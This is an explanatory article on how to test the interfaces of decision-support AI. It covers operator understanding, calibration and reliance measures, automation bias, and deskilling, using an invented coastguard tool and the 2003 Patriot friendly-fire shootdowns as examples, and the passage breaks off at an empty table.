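# Testing the interface of decision-support AI: operator understanding, deliberation and skill loss

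## What is tested, and why the accuracy of the AI is not enough

A decision-support AI gives a person information, a prediction or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use such systems to mark suspicious areas on scans, and armed forces use them to classify radar tracks. The operator is the person who uses the output to decide, such as an analyst, a clinician or a pilot. The interface is everything through which the operator and the AI exchange information, including what appears, when and in what form, and what the operator can do in response. Designers also choose an interaction configuration, which is how work is divided and ordered between the operator and the AI. For instance, a radiologist may see the software's marks before reading the scan, only after recording a first opinion, or only on request. Specialists use the term human-machine teaming when the person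 and the machine pursue the same goal, both affect the situation, and coordinate their actions.

Developers usually report how often the AI is right on a set of test cases. That figure measures the AI alone, but the operator's decision is what affects the patient or the ship's crew. The test must therefore cover the operator and the AI working together through a particular interface. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The obstacles were in the clinic environment, and researchers discovered them only in the field.

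The way a human and an AI share the work can by itself change the result. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) simulated a vehicle crossing mined terrain behind a drone that scanned the road. It varied how a human and an AI shared the work of classifying the footage and choosing the route. In one version the human had to approve the AI's classification, and in another the AI could overrule the human. Results changed significantly although the technical performance stayed constant, and the combinations did not always perform between the levels of the human alone and the AI alone. But the humans were also simulated, using a set of rules. One rule relaxed the approver's threshold after each correct AI decision and raised it by 20% after a mine strike. The simulation therefore supports testing different ways of sharing the work, but it cannot show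 how real operators would behave in them.

Defence testers have begun to accept the wider scope. The US Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), includes human-machine teaming and calibrated trust among the things to test. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues argue in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) that human users should be involved throughout a system's life.

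### A coastguard tool with two interfaces

In this invented example, a coastguard gives its watch officers a tool that reads vessel tracks and flags vessels in distress. On 1,000 test cases, some with a vessel in distress and some without, the tool is right in 900. The officers can accept or override each output. The coastguard tries two interfaces to the same tool on the same cases.

| | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | AI errors caught | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
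|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Interface A | 20 | 60 | 940 |
| Interface B | 45 | 25 | 880 |

The last column is the tool's 900 correct outputs, minus those that officers overrode, plus the errors they caught. Officers improve on the tool only if they catch more errors than they introduce. With interface A, they catch 60 errors and introduce 20. With interface B, they catch 25 and introduce 45, so the coastguard would have made more correct decisions by following the tool every time.

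Officers override the AI's outputs about equally often in both trials, 80 times with interface A and 70 times with interface B. They are better at choosing which outputs to override with A, where three in four overrides are justified, than with B, where little more than one in three are.

A real trial would have to report missed sinkings and needless lifeboat launches separately, because they count as equal mistakes in the total. It would also have to report how the officers would do without the tool, which the total leaves out. That comparison matters because, as the National Academies point out, people working with an AI can perform worse than the same people without it.

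### Four things an operator can pass or fail

Counting correct decisions shows whether operators act correctly on the AI's output. Tests must also establish whether operators understand the output, deliberate over it, and keep the ability to do the task without the AI. Operators can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others, as a few imagined watches with the coastguard tool show.

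Understanding means having a sound mental model, a working idea of how the AI behaves that lets the operator predict what it will do. It includes boundary awareness, which is knowing the conditions in which the AI works well or badly. Suppose an officer knows that the tool mistakes trawlers hauling their nets for disabled vessels, and she recognises that it has flagged such a trawler. She has forty seconds to respond and needs a supervisor's code to dismiss the flag, so she launches the lifeboat. The fault for the wrong launch lies in the interface, because she understood the AI's mistake.

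On another night, a colleague accepts every output without looking at the chart. The sea is calm, all the outputs happen to be correct, and his record is perfect. But he has not deliberated, that is, weighed each output against other evidence and alternatives before deciding. He would pass a test that scored only his decisions, but he might make a wrong one on the next rough night.

Deliberation can also lead to a wrong decision. An officer might check the weather, call the vessel, get no answer, conclude that the skipper is asleep and cancel a correct flag. One such case is not an argument against deliberating, but it does mean that testers cannot infer the quality of the deliberation from the outcome, or vice versa.

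A trial also has to measure unaided performance, which is how well the operator does the task with the AI switched off. An officer could understand the tool, use it well and think carefully for years, and still find during an outage that she can no longer read a raw track. This is deskilling if she once had the skill and lost it because of working with the AI. Her aided record would not show the loss, so the trial has to estimate the skilling effect, which is the difference between her unaided performance and what it would have been had she never used the AI.

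### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Writing about military decision support in 2023, Stewart and Hinds, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, described it as a failure to challenge the output or look for contrary information, especially when time is short. They cite a medical example in which false AI outputs made experienced radiologists' diagnoses less accurate.

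The opposite failure is to ignore good advice, which human-factors researchers call disuse. A common cause is a run of false alarms, after which the operator learns to dismiss alerts, including real ones. Both failures concern reliance, the observed behaviour of following the output. Trust is distinct from reliance because it is a belief about the system. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

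Operators can accept too many bad outputs and reject too many good ones at the same time, so adjusting how much they trust the tool may not fix both failures. In the coastguard figures, officers using interface B let more errors through than officers using A (75 against 40) and also reject more good outputs (45 against 20). Telling them to trust the tool more would reduce their wrong overrides, but they would probably catch fewer errors as well. If they accepted every output, they would score 900, which is better than their current 880 but makes the officer superfluous. To score above 900, they need help telling the tool's good outputs from its bad ones.

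Not every uncaught error is a case of automation bias. If the radar picture, the radio and the chart were all consistent with a wrong output, the officer had no evidence that it was wrong. To diagnose bias, testers need to know what contrary evidence was available, and preferably what operators conclude from that evidence when they have not seen the output.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented military case comes from the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is the US Army's air and missile defence system, and its software classifies the objects that its radar tracks. On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry, the battery's crew saw a symbol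 indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no response. The track met all the classification criteria, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent towards its airfield met them. Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

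In April, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. Adding people to a decision evidently does not guarantee that one of them will dissent.

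Patriot did well at its main task in that war, defence against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. Yet two of the eleven engagements by US units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The Board partly blamed a mismatch between the system's design and its setting. Largely automatic operation, with operators who had learned to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, there were some 41,000 coalition flights and only those nine missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to produce at least one error.

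Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, which left the operators with poor situation awareness (the ability to perceive what is happening, understand what it means and project what will happen next). The Ministry of Defence also lists missing identification codes, aircraft routing and misleading instructions to aircrew. The operators had little time to deliberate, though accounts differ on how much. The RAF Board, which had the accident recorder and the witness statements, put it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds.

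Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the operators' conduct as automation bias, but he traces it to choices that developers, trainers and commanders had made years before. He reports that a series of operational tests had already indicated that Patriot misclassified tracks. The developers assumed that operators would compensate, but no test checked whether they could. Measuring operators and software together on misclassified tracks would have tested that assumption before the war. When the Army later tested a software version meant to correct the failings of 2003, Hawley found that conditions like those behind the shootdowns were still frequent. The test crews were also poorly trained, which made it hard to tell how much of the result was due to the system and how much to the crews.

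The record also contains some sign of skill loss. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which reported that some of the skills Patriot officers needed for situation awareness had "atrophied" over twelve years. The briefing attributed this to training that concentrated on ballistic missiles. Automation was not the stated cause, so this is not evidence of deskilling by AI, but it does show crews succeeding at the task they practised while losing skill at a related one.

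### What an interface cannot repair

An interface helps by giving operators grounds for telling a correct output from a wrong one, but better design cannot supply those grounds if none exist. If the coastguard tool's 100 errors have no connection with anything an officer can observe, an officer who overrides 100 outputs at random will cancel about 90 correct ones and catch about 10 errors. The number of correct decisions then falls from 900 to about 820. An override helps only when the output is more likely wrong than right, so without a cue the officer does best to accept every output.

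Suppose instead that most errors occur in heavy swell. The interface can show wave height beside each flag, and officers can learn to check those cases by other means. This improvement depends on a pattern in the tool's errors, which the interface only reveals. Likewise, a confidence score helps if errors tend to have low scores, and whether they do depends on the AI. Officers can always investigate each vessel from scratch, but then the tool has contributed little.

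Machine learning makes this problem more pressing. The National Academies observe that older decision-support software might perform poorly, but it performed consistently. Learned systems can fail on data only slightly different from their training data. In one incident, a Tesla's software mistook the moon for a traffic light. Software updates may change the pattern of failures again and leave operators with an outdated mental model of the system. The committee therefore wants tests with users before each update, particularly one that changes the system's behaviour or the information displayed. It also insists that operator training can never substitute for proper design and testing.

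Stewart and Hinds add that AI systems have often behaved in ways that neither users nor developers could explain, even after extensive analysis. For an operator, though, unpredictable failures are a bigger problem than unexplained ones, because a watch officer can learn that the tool fails in heavy swell even if nobody knows why.

Satisfaction surveys cannot replace any of these tests. A survey can record that operators feel they understand the output, but not whether they can predict the next one. An officer using interface B may rate it highly because nobody tells him about the vessels he wrongly dismissed, and he cannot report the decline of a skill he has not had to use. Hawley encountered this problem in the later Patriot test, where testers treated the operators' effect on performance as a secondary matter that questionnaires could mostly cover. He objected that operators new to a system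 often "don't know what they don't know". He would keep questionnaires as one source among several, and they are a reasonable way to find out that a symbol is hard to read or a control is in the wrong place.

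## Testing whether operators understand the output

Operators can understand one thing about a decision-support AI and misunderstand another. A watch officer may read a flag correctly without knowing how much to trust it. She may know that the tool is right nine times in ten but not which vessels it gets wrong. The table lists four things she should understand, each with a question a coastguard could use to test it.

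| What the officer should understand | A question that tests it | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What this output means | What does the amber triangle beside this vessel mean? | The designers' definition |
| How certain it is | How likely is this flag to be right? | The truth about the vessels, over many flags |
| How the tool behaves in general (her mental model) | Here is a new track. What will the tool's output be? | The tool's actual output |
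| Where the tool fails (her boundary awareness) | On which of these two tracks is the tool more likely to err? | Its measured error rates in those conditions |

Whether operators know what an output means is the easiest of these to test. If the screen shows the number 70 beside a flag, officers might read the number as the probability of distress, the severity of the emergency or the quality of the radar track. Testers can show officers the screen and ask how many of 100 vessels with that score would be in distress. They should do this before any other test, because an officer who takes the score for severity will later seem to misjudge the tool's reliability when she has only misread a label.

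### Predicting the tool's next output

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that researchers usually find out what people believe about a system through structured interviews or by questioning them while they work. A prediction test also checks whether those beliefs are good enough to use. A coastguard could run such a test in five steps.

1. Testers run the tool on cases the officers have never seen and store the outputs. They include enough of the tool's errors to score separately.
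2. Officers practise on other cases, where they see the track, the tool's output and the truth.
3. An officer sees a new track without the output and records her own judgement of it.
4. She predicts the tool's output and states how likely it is to be right.
5. Testers compare her predictions with the stored outputs and with the truth.

An operator's own judgement matters in these tests because she can predict the tool's answers quite well by assuming that it will agree with her. Suppose the tool is right on 80 of 100 test cases and she judges all 100 correctly herself. She would then predict 80 of its answers correctly without knowing anything about it, but fail to predict any of its 20 errors. Testers therefore need her score on the tool's errors, which is zero here, as well as her total score.

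When flags are rare, officers can also score well without understanding the tool. If it flags 5 tracks in 100, an officer who always predicts "no flag" is right 95 times. Testers can correct for this by reporting results separately for flagged and unflagged tracks, or by using equal numbers of each. They must also decide whether to reveal the tool's output after each prediction. Officers who see it will learn during the test, which helps testers measure how fast they learn but makes it harder to measure what they knew at the start.

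In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how well lay people understood a model that predicted New York apartment prices. Their first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 online participants to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two or eight features, with its formula either visible or hidden. These four groups saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the model was presented. After ten practice apartments, participants in these four groups guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

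When the model predicts a number, such as a price, the score is the simulation error, |m − u|, where m is the model's prediction and u is the participant's guess at it. If the model predicts $1.2 million and the participant guesses $1 million, the error is $200,000. Participants who could see the formula of the two-feature model had the smallest errors.

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found that complex systems can be predictable too. They showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts, ranked by one of 25 algorithms, and told them nothing about how it worked. Participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would be right half the time. They did best when three conditions held: they recognised the concept the algorithm followed, the concept formed a single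 idea, and the algorithm applied it much as they would. Some algorithms built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) met all three conditions, and people predicted them accurately. When any condition failed, accuracy was close to chance, even for algorithms that simply counted terms. Ranking posts is very different from classifying vessels, but testers would be unwise to infer from a tool's size or type how predictable its operators will find it.

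Popowski and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that predicting an AI's behaviour and detecting its errors are distinct tasks, so the officer in step 4 has to do both.

### Confidence that matches the record

An officer's confidence in the AI is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Of the outputs she rates as 80% likely to be correct, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, testers sort her ratings into bands and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more outputs:

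ECE = Σ (n/N) × |c − a|

Here n is the number of outputs in a band, N is the number in all bands, c is the officer's average confidence in the band, and a is the share of outputs in the band that were correct. A perfectly calibrated officer scores zero. Suppose an officer rates 100 outputs as follows.

| Her confidence | Outputs | Correct | Share correct | Gap × share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
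| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 |

Her ECE is 0.10 because she believes the outputs she favours too much and the others too little. A comparison of averages would have shown almost no error, since her average confidence is 78% and the tool is right 76% of the time.

To override well, officers also need discrimination, the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. Good calibration does not guarantee it. A colleague who rates every output 76% has an ECE of zero but cannot tell a good output from a bad one. Testers can measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct output received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect score is 1. The colleague scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the first officer scores about 0.57.

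Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, applied both measures to LLMs. In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers also calculated the model's internal confidence, which participants did not see, from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. The participants' calibration was also much worse than the model's. The explanations did not convey the model's internal confidence, which would have helped participants judge the answers.

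On multiple-choice questions, participants were mostly overconfident. But the researchers had chosen questions from across the range of model confidence, and the two models answered only 55% and 50% of them correctly. Someone with a fair idea of a model's usual accuracy could look overconfident on such a hard set. A coastguard that adds errors to a test has the same problem, and should weight the cases back to their normal frequency before calculating the ECE. The poor discrimination is harder to dismiss. However, most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old.

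### Finding out where the tool fails

Confidence ratings show whether officers can spot bad outputs, but not which cues they use. In a boundary test, testers deliberately vary the conditions. They might show officers two tracks that differ only in the height of the swell and ask which one the tool is more likely to get wrong. Some pairs should differ only in something that doesn't affect the tool, such as how cluttered the chart is. Otherwise an officer could pass by assuming that the tool makes mistakes wherever a person would.

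In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Han, Balepur and colleagues ran a boundary test in which participants' choices had consequences. They gave 45 online workers 16 French speech passages with machine translations into English. For each passage, participants chose which sentences to send to a "professional" for retranslation. A separate question-answering program then used the resulting text to answer a question about the passage. Because the program gave the answer, participants' general knowledge could not raise their scores.

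Participants earned 12 points for a right answer, reduced in proportion to the share of sentences sent for retranslation, and lost six for a wrong one. The researchers scored them by their regret, the best possible reward minus the reward they received. For example, if one mistranslation in a four-sentence passage would cause a wrong answer, a participant would get the best possible reward by sending only that sentence for retranslation.

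| Sentences sent | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only the faulty one | 9 | 0 |
| The faulty one and one other | 6 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 9 |
| None | −6 | 15 |

Regret penalises both blind acceptance and indiscriminate checking, so participants could do well only by knowing where the translation failed. Over the session, regret fell among people with fluent or intermediate French but rose among those with basic French, because they sent more and more sentences for retranslation to avoid the penalty. If the test had counted only right answers, their caution could have looked like understanding.

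Participants responded most to incomplete or unnatural English. Errors linked to the topic of the passage were the hardest to detect, although the system had done worse on sport than on science. Participants were better at learning to recognise a bad translation than at learning when to expect one. An officer in the same position would notice a garbled output but accept a plausible wrong one in heavy swell. Each language group had only 13 to 18 members. The researchers also chose 11 passages with harmful errors and only five without, so people may not learn at the same speed from a system that fails less often.

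### Keeping track of the situation

An operator can understand the AI and still lose track of the situation it describes. In a 1995 experiment by the engineer Mica Endsley, operators understood their situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) cite this experiment in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* as a reason for military testers to measure situation awareness directly.

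One way to test whether operators understand the output is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which testers stop a simulation at random moments, hide the displays and question the operator. They might ask a watch officer where the fishing vessels are, which is in most danger, and which will reach the reef first if nobody acts. These questions test perception, comprehension and projection in turn, and testers score the answers against the simulation's record.

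To write good questions, testers first carry out a goal-directed task analysis, in which they interview experts about an operator's goals, the decisions these require and the information each decision needs. With a decision-support AI, some questions should concern vessels that the tool has not flagged, because an officer who has stopped checking unflagged vessels might answer all the other questions correctly.

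The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The operator receives a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when the workload allows. The score is how long the operator takes to answer correctly, since an aware operator should either know the answer or know where to look.

SAGAT interrupts the task, so it is unsuitable for live operations. SPAM adds a second task that competes for the operator's attention, and operators who can postpone a question tend to answer it in quiet moments, so their busiest moments go unmeasured. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. SAGAT also detected the difference researchers expected in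 85.5% of comparisons, against 64% for SPAM. The two methods predicted performance about equally well.

The detection rates call for some caution because Endsley devised SAGAT. They also assume that the researchers' expectations were right. If a new display truly made no difference, finding none would count against the measure. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which draws together 14 systematic reviews, likewise recommends SAGAT as current best practice, but much of its evidence comes from Endsley's own analyses. Salmon et al., in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, note that most measures follow a particular theory of situation awareness, and SAGAT follows Endsley's.

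Green and colleagues accept that neither method fits easily into a realistic military exercise. They suggest attaching short simulator sessions to the exercise, or holding a separate event of less than a day that testers can pause.

Many testers prefer the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), because operators fill it in after the mission. They rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available. But SART measures only how aware operators think they were. An officer who never noticed a drifting yacht cannot lower her rating for missing it. Green and colleagues report that SART predicts mission performance weakly and does not predict answers to factual questions, and critics complain that it mostly measures workload. It is still useful alongside SAGAT, because the two together can identify an officer who rates her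 awareness highly but answers SAGAT's questions badly. She is a particular concern because she has no reason to look again.

Testers should not infer operators' situation awareness from their task performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two.

### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Developers often add explanations or confidence scores to help operators understand the output, but the apartment experiments show that explaining a model can make people worse at correcting its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended their test with two unusual apartments, one of them an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this flat far too high. Participants who could see the formula, including the $350,000 per bathroom,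 corrected the price less than those who could not. The result was the same with another 750 people when the researchers scaled prices down to typical American levels.

The researchers suspected information overload. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual layouts, and the difference between visible and hidden formulas almost disappeared. Seeing the formula had helped people predict the model's output on ordinary apartments, but it seems to have distracted them from the odd ones. The finding rests on very few unusual cases, though it recurred across experiments. A test with only ordinary cases would have missed this distraction and favoured the visible formula.

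Operators also learn different things from different explanations. Han and colleagues divided 45 participants into three equal groups. One group received a transcript of what the translation system had heard, another received a translation with likely errors highlighted, and the third received no explanation. Transcripts improved participants' mental models the most, probably because they showed where an error began, such as a misheard word. Highlights raised accuracy but encouraged participants to rely on them too much, and their mental models developed less. The highlighting program also had access to a correct English text, which would not be available in real use. Highlights would therefore be less accurate there, and users who depended on them would be more exposed to errors. Because the groups were small, the result is best treated as a reason to test both kinds of explanation with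 the intended operators.

Uncertainty can also appear in the wording of an answer. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 people explanations that combined three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. Participants trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and "I am not sure" least. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence).

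The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved. Matching wording to confidence therefore looks promising, but the researchers only reanalyzed existing responses and did not test such an interface with a new group.

Even in the matched subset, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't have a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A watch officer, by contrast, can call the vessel to check. Showing uncertainty is most useful when the operator has the time and means to do so.

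*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the confidence signals of LLMs typically separate right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. Although this is well above chance, a model in one of the paper's examples would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Operators who ignored every low-confidence output would also lose many good ones.

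All these experiments used lay people. Clinicians and watch officers know much more about their tasks, which could make an explanation easier to check, but they may have only seconds to read it. A separate test of reliance is needed to find out whether explanations change what operators do, as well as what they understand.

### Does an operator need to know how the tool works?

One reasonable objection is that officers need to know only when to rely on the tool, not how it works. Popowski and colleagues point out that people can use a refrigerator's controls without understanding the cooling cycle. A short list of rules might be enough for the watch room, such as trusting the tool in calm water and checking it in heavy swell. The apartment experiments partly support this objection, because people who saw the model's formula were better at predicting its output but no better at correcting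 it. If the objection is right, a coastguard could keep the boundary test and drop the prediction test.

A list, however, covers only the conditions somebody has already tried. Suppose a sailing race is becalmed on the first windless day of the season, and forty yachts drift with the tide. An officer with the list sees calm water and trusts the tool. A colleague who knows that the tool judges distress from speed and heading alone expects it to flag the whole fleet, even though she has never seen this happen. Similarly, a Patriot crew that knew how broad the missile criteria were might have realised that a friendly aircraft descending to its base could meet them.

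Testers also can't always tell which changes in conditions will matter. In the simulated mined-road crossing described earlier, Singh (2025) enlarged the map but kept the density of mines and the confidence the same. The relative performance of some ways of combining human and AI changed greatly. Because the humans were simulated, the result cannot show that knowledge of the AI would have helped, but it shows how a change that looks harmless can fall outside what testers have measured.

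This reply supports teaching officers what information the tool uses, what information it lacks and what kinds of cases its developers trained it on, but not how neural networks work. Even this teaching may not be enough, since the apartment buyers had the crucial fact on the screen and still overlooked its consequence. A coastguard could test this for its own tool by giving one group of officers the list, and another the list plus a ten-minute account of what the tool uses. Both groups would then face a condition that neither had met in training. If the second group were no better at predicting the tool's errors, the coastguard could leave the account out.

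### When an update changes the tool

An update can leave officers with an outdated mental model of the tool, so their earlier test scores no longer show how well they understand it. An update can even make officers' decisions worse while improving the tool itself.

Suppose that on 1,000 cases the old version makes 80 errors on trawlers and 20 on other vessels. Officers know it is unreliable on trawlers, so they check those outputs by radio, correct all 80 errors, and accept everything else. The new version makes 10 errors on trawlers but 50 on other vessels, mostly yachts, and the officers still check only the trawler outputs.

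| | Tool alone | Officers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 900 right | 980 right |
| New version | 940 right | 950 right |

The tool makes 40 more correct decisions, but the officers make 30 fewer. They are now checking the wrong vessels, and the developer's accuracy figures would not show this.

Officers may correct their mental models with experience. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) cites research by Gero and colleagues on a cooperative word-guessing game, in which people tended to revise their ideas about the AI when it did something unexpected. But officers who accept an output about a yacht and never learn what happened to the yacht won't see any mistake that would prompt them to revise their ideas.

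When retesting officers, testers can use only the tracks where the old and new versions give different outputs. They can find these by running both versions on the same tracks, then ask officers to predict the new version's output. An officer who still expects the old version's behaviour will tend to predict its output, and the coastguard can see from her mistakes what she has to relearn.

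## Testing whether operators act correctly on the output

An officer may know that the tool fails in heavy swell and still accept a bad flag on a rough night, because she is busy or because the flag looks convincing. To find out whether she would, testers have to give her real outputs, some of them wrong, and record what she does. Her final decisions alone don't show how the tool influenced her, since she might have made the same ones without it, so testers often ask for her answer both before and after she sees the output.

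### Answer, see the output, answer again

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) took this test from research on how people use human advisers. The operator judges a case alone, sees the AI's output, and gives a final answer. Testers score only the cases where her first answer differed from the output, because when the two match, it is unclear whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If the question is yes or no, either she or the AI was right at first, and she either keeps her answer or changes it, so there are four possible outcomes.

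| First answer | AI's output | Final answer | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched to a good output |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected a good output |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Held against a bad output |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed a bad output |

Two rates summarise them:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to the AI ÷ cases with the operator wrong and the AI right

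Relative self-reliance (RSR) = holds against the AI ÷ cases with the operator right and the AI wrong

A perfect operator scores 1 on both RAIR and RSR. An operator who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never follows it has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1, so testers need to report the two scores together.

Researchers use different names for these outcomes. Schemmer and colleagues call a switch to a good output "correct AI reliance", and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls it "positive AI reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures, lists a scheme in which the same behaviour is "beneficial over-reliance". Comparing published results therefore requires checking the definitions. The review also finds limited research on whether the measures are valid across domains.

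### Interface B under test

Suppose the coastguard tests interface B, the weaker of its two, on 200 tracks. For each track, the officers judge whether the vessel is in distress. Testers have added errors, so the tool is right on 160 tracks, or 80%, compared with 90% at sea. When the tool agrees with an officer, she keeps her answer.

| Before the officers saw the output | Cases | Final answers right |
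|---|---|---|
| Officers and tool both right | 120 | 120 |
| Only the tool right | 40 | 32 (switched) |
| Only the officers right | 25 | 10 (held) |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 162 |

RAIR is 32/40, or 0.80, and RSR is 10/25, or 0.40. The officers' final answers are 81% right, compared with 80% for the tool and 72.5% for their own first answers. Interface B appears to have made the officers and the tool more accurate together than either was alone.

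But the tool makes fewer errors at sea. When it was right in the test, the officers' final answer was right in 152 of 160 cases, or 95%. When it was wrong, they were right in 10 of 40, or 25%. If they behave the same way at sea, they will score:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 25% = 88%

The tool alone scores 90%, which is now better than the officers do with it. The tool makes fewer errors for them to catch, so they lose more correct answers through wrong overrides than they gain by catching errors. By the same calculation, the officers improve on the tool only when it is right less than about 83% of the time. They would score about 74% at sea without the tool, so it still helps them a great deal.

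Schemmer and colleagues express the comparison with the AI as an inequality. The team beats the AI if

RSR × (cases where only the operator is right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI is right)

In the test, the officers caught 10 of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode 8 correct outputs. In 1,000 cases at sea, they would catch 25 errors but introduce 45. Testers also have to check separately that operators using the AI do better than operators working alone.

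The researchers' own experiment shows how far an enriched test can be from normal use. They asked 200 online participants to classify 16 hotel reviews each as genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. Participants' final answers were right 54% to 56% of the time, slightly above the AI's 50%. The reported rates imply that, at the AI's normal accuracy, participants would be right on about two reviews in three, far below the AI's 86%. This assumes that their first answers were equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong.

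### Following too often or following the wrong outputs

A high RSR can mean that an operator recognises bad outputs, or simply that she rarely changes her mind. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, separates the two. The signal here is an error by the AI, and the operator responds to it by holding to her own answer. In the coastguard test, the officers held in 40% of the disagreements where the tool was wrong (hits) and in 20% of those where it was right (false alarms). Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between these two rates after converting each to a position on the standard normal curve:

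d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.20) = −0.25 + 0.84 = 0.59

A d′ of zero would mean that officers held equally often whether the tool was right or wrong. The officers' d′ is somewhat above zero. The theory's other quantity, the criterion, describes how willing they are to hold.

Suppose instructors on a training course urge the officers to trust the tool, and RAIR then rises from 0.80 to 0.90 while RSR falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Their d′ is now 0.61, practically the same as before, so the course has changed their criterion without helping them recognise errors. Their score at sea would rise to about 89%, which is still lower than the tool's score alone.

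In the hotel-review study, participants who received no explanations mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. They held in 72% of cases where the AI was wrong and in 70% of cases where it was right. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the two rates are nearly the same. Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as one would expect if trust mainly shifts the criterion.

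In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how much each kind of failure lowers performance. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. The coastguard's officers went with the tool in 47 of 65 disagreements (72%), 32 times when it was right and 15 times when it was wrong. A perfect judge would have gone with it 40 times (62%), so the officers over-rely on it. To find out how much this lowers the officers' performance, Guo and colleagues compare four scores.

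| Score | Coastguard test |
|---|---|
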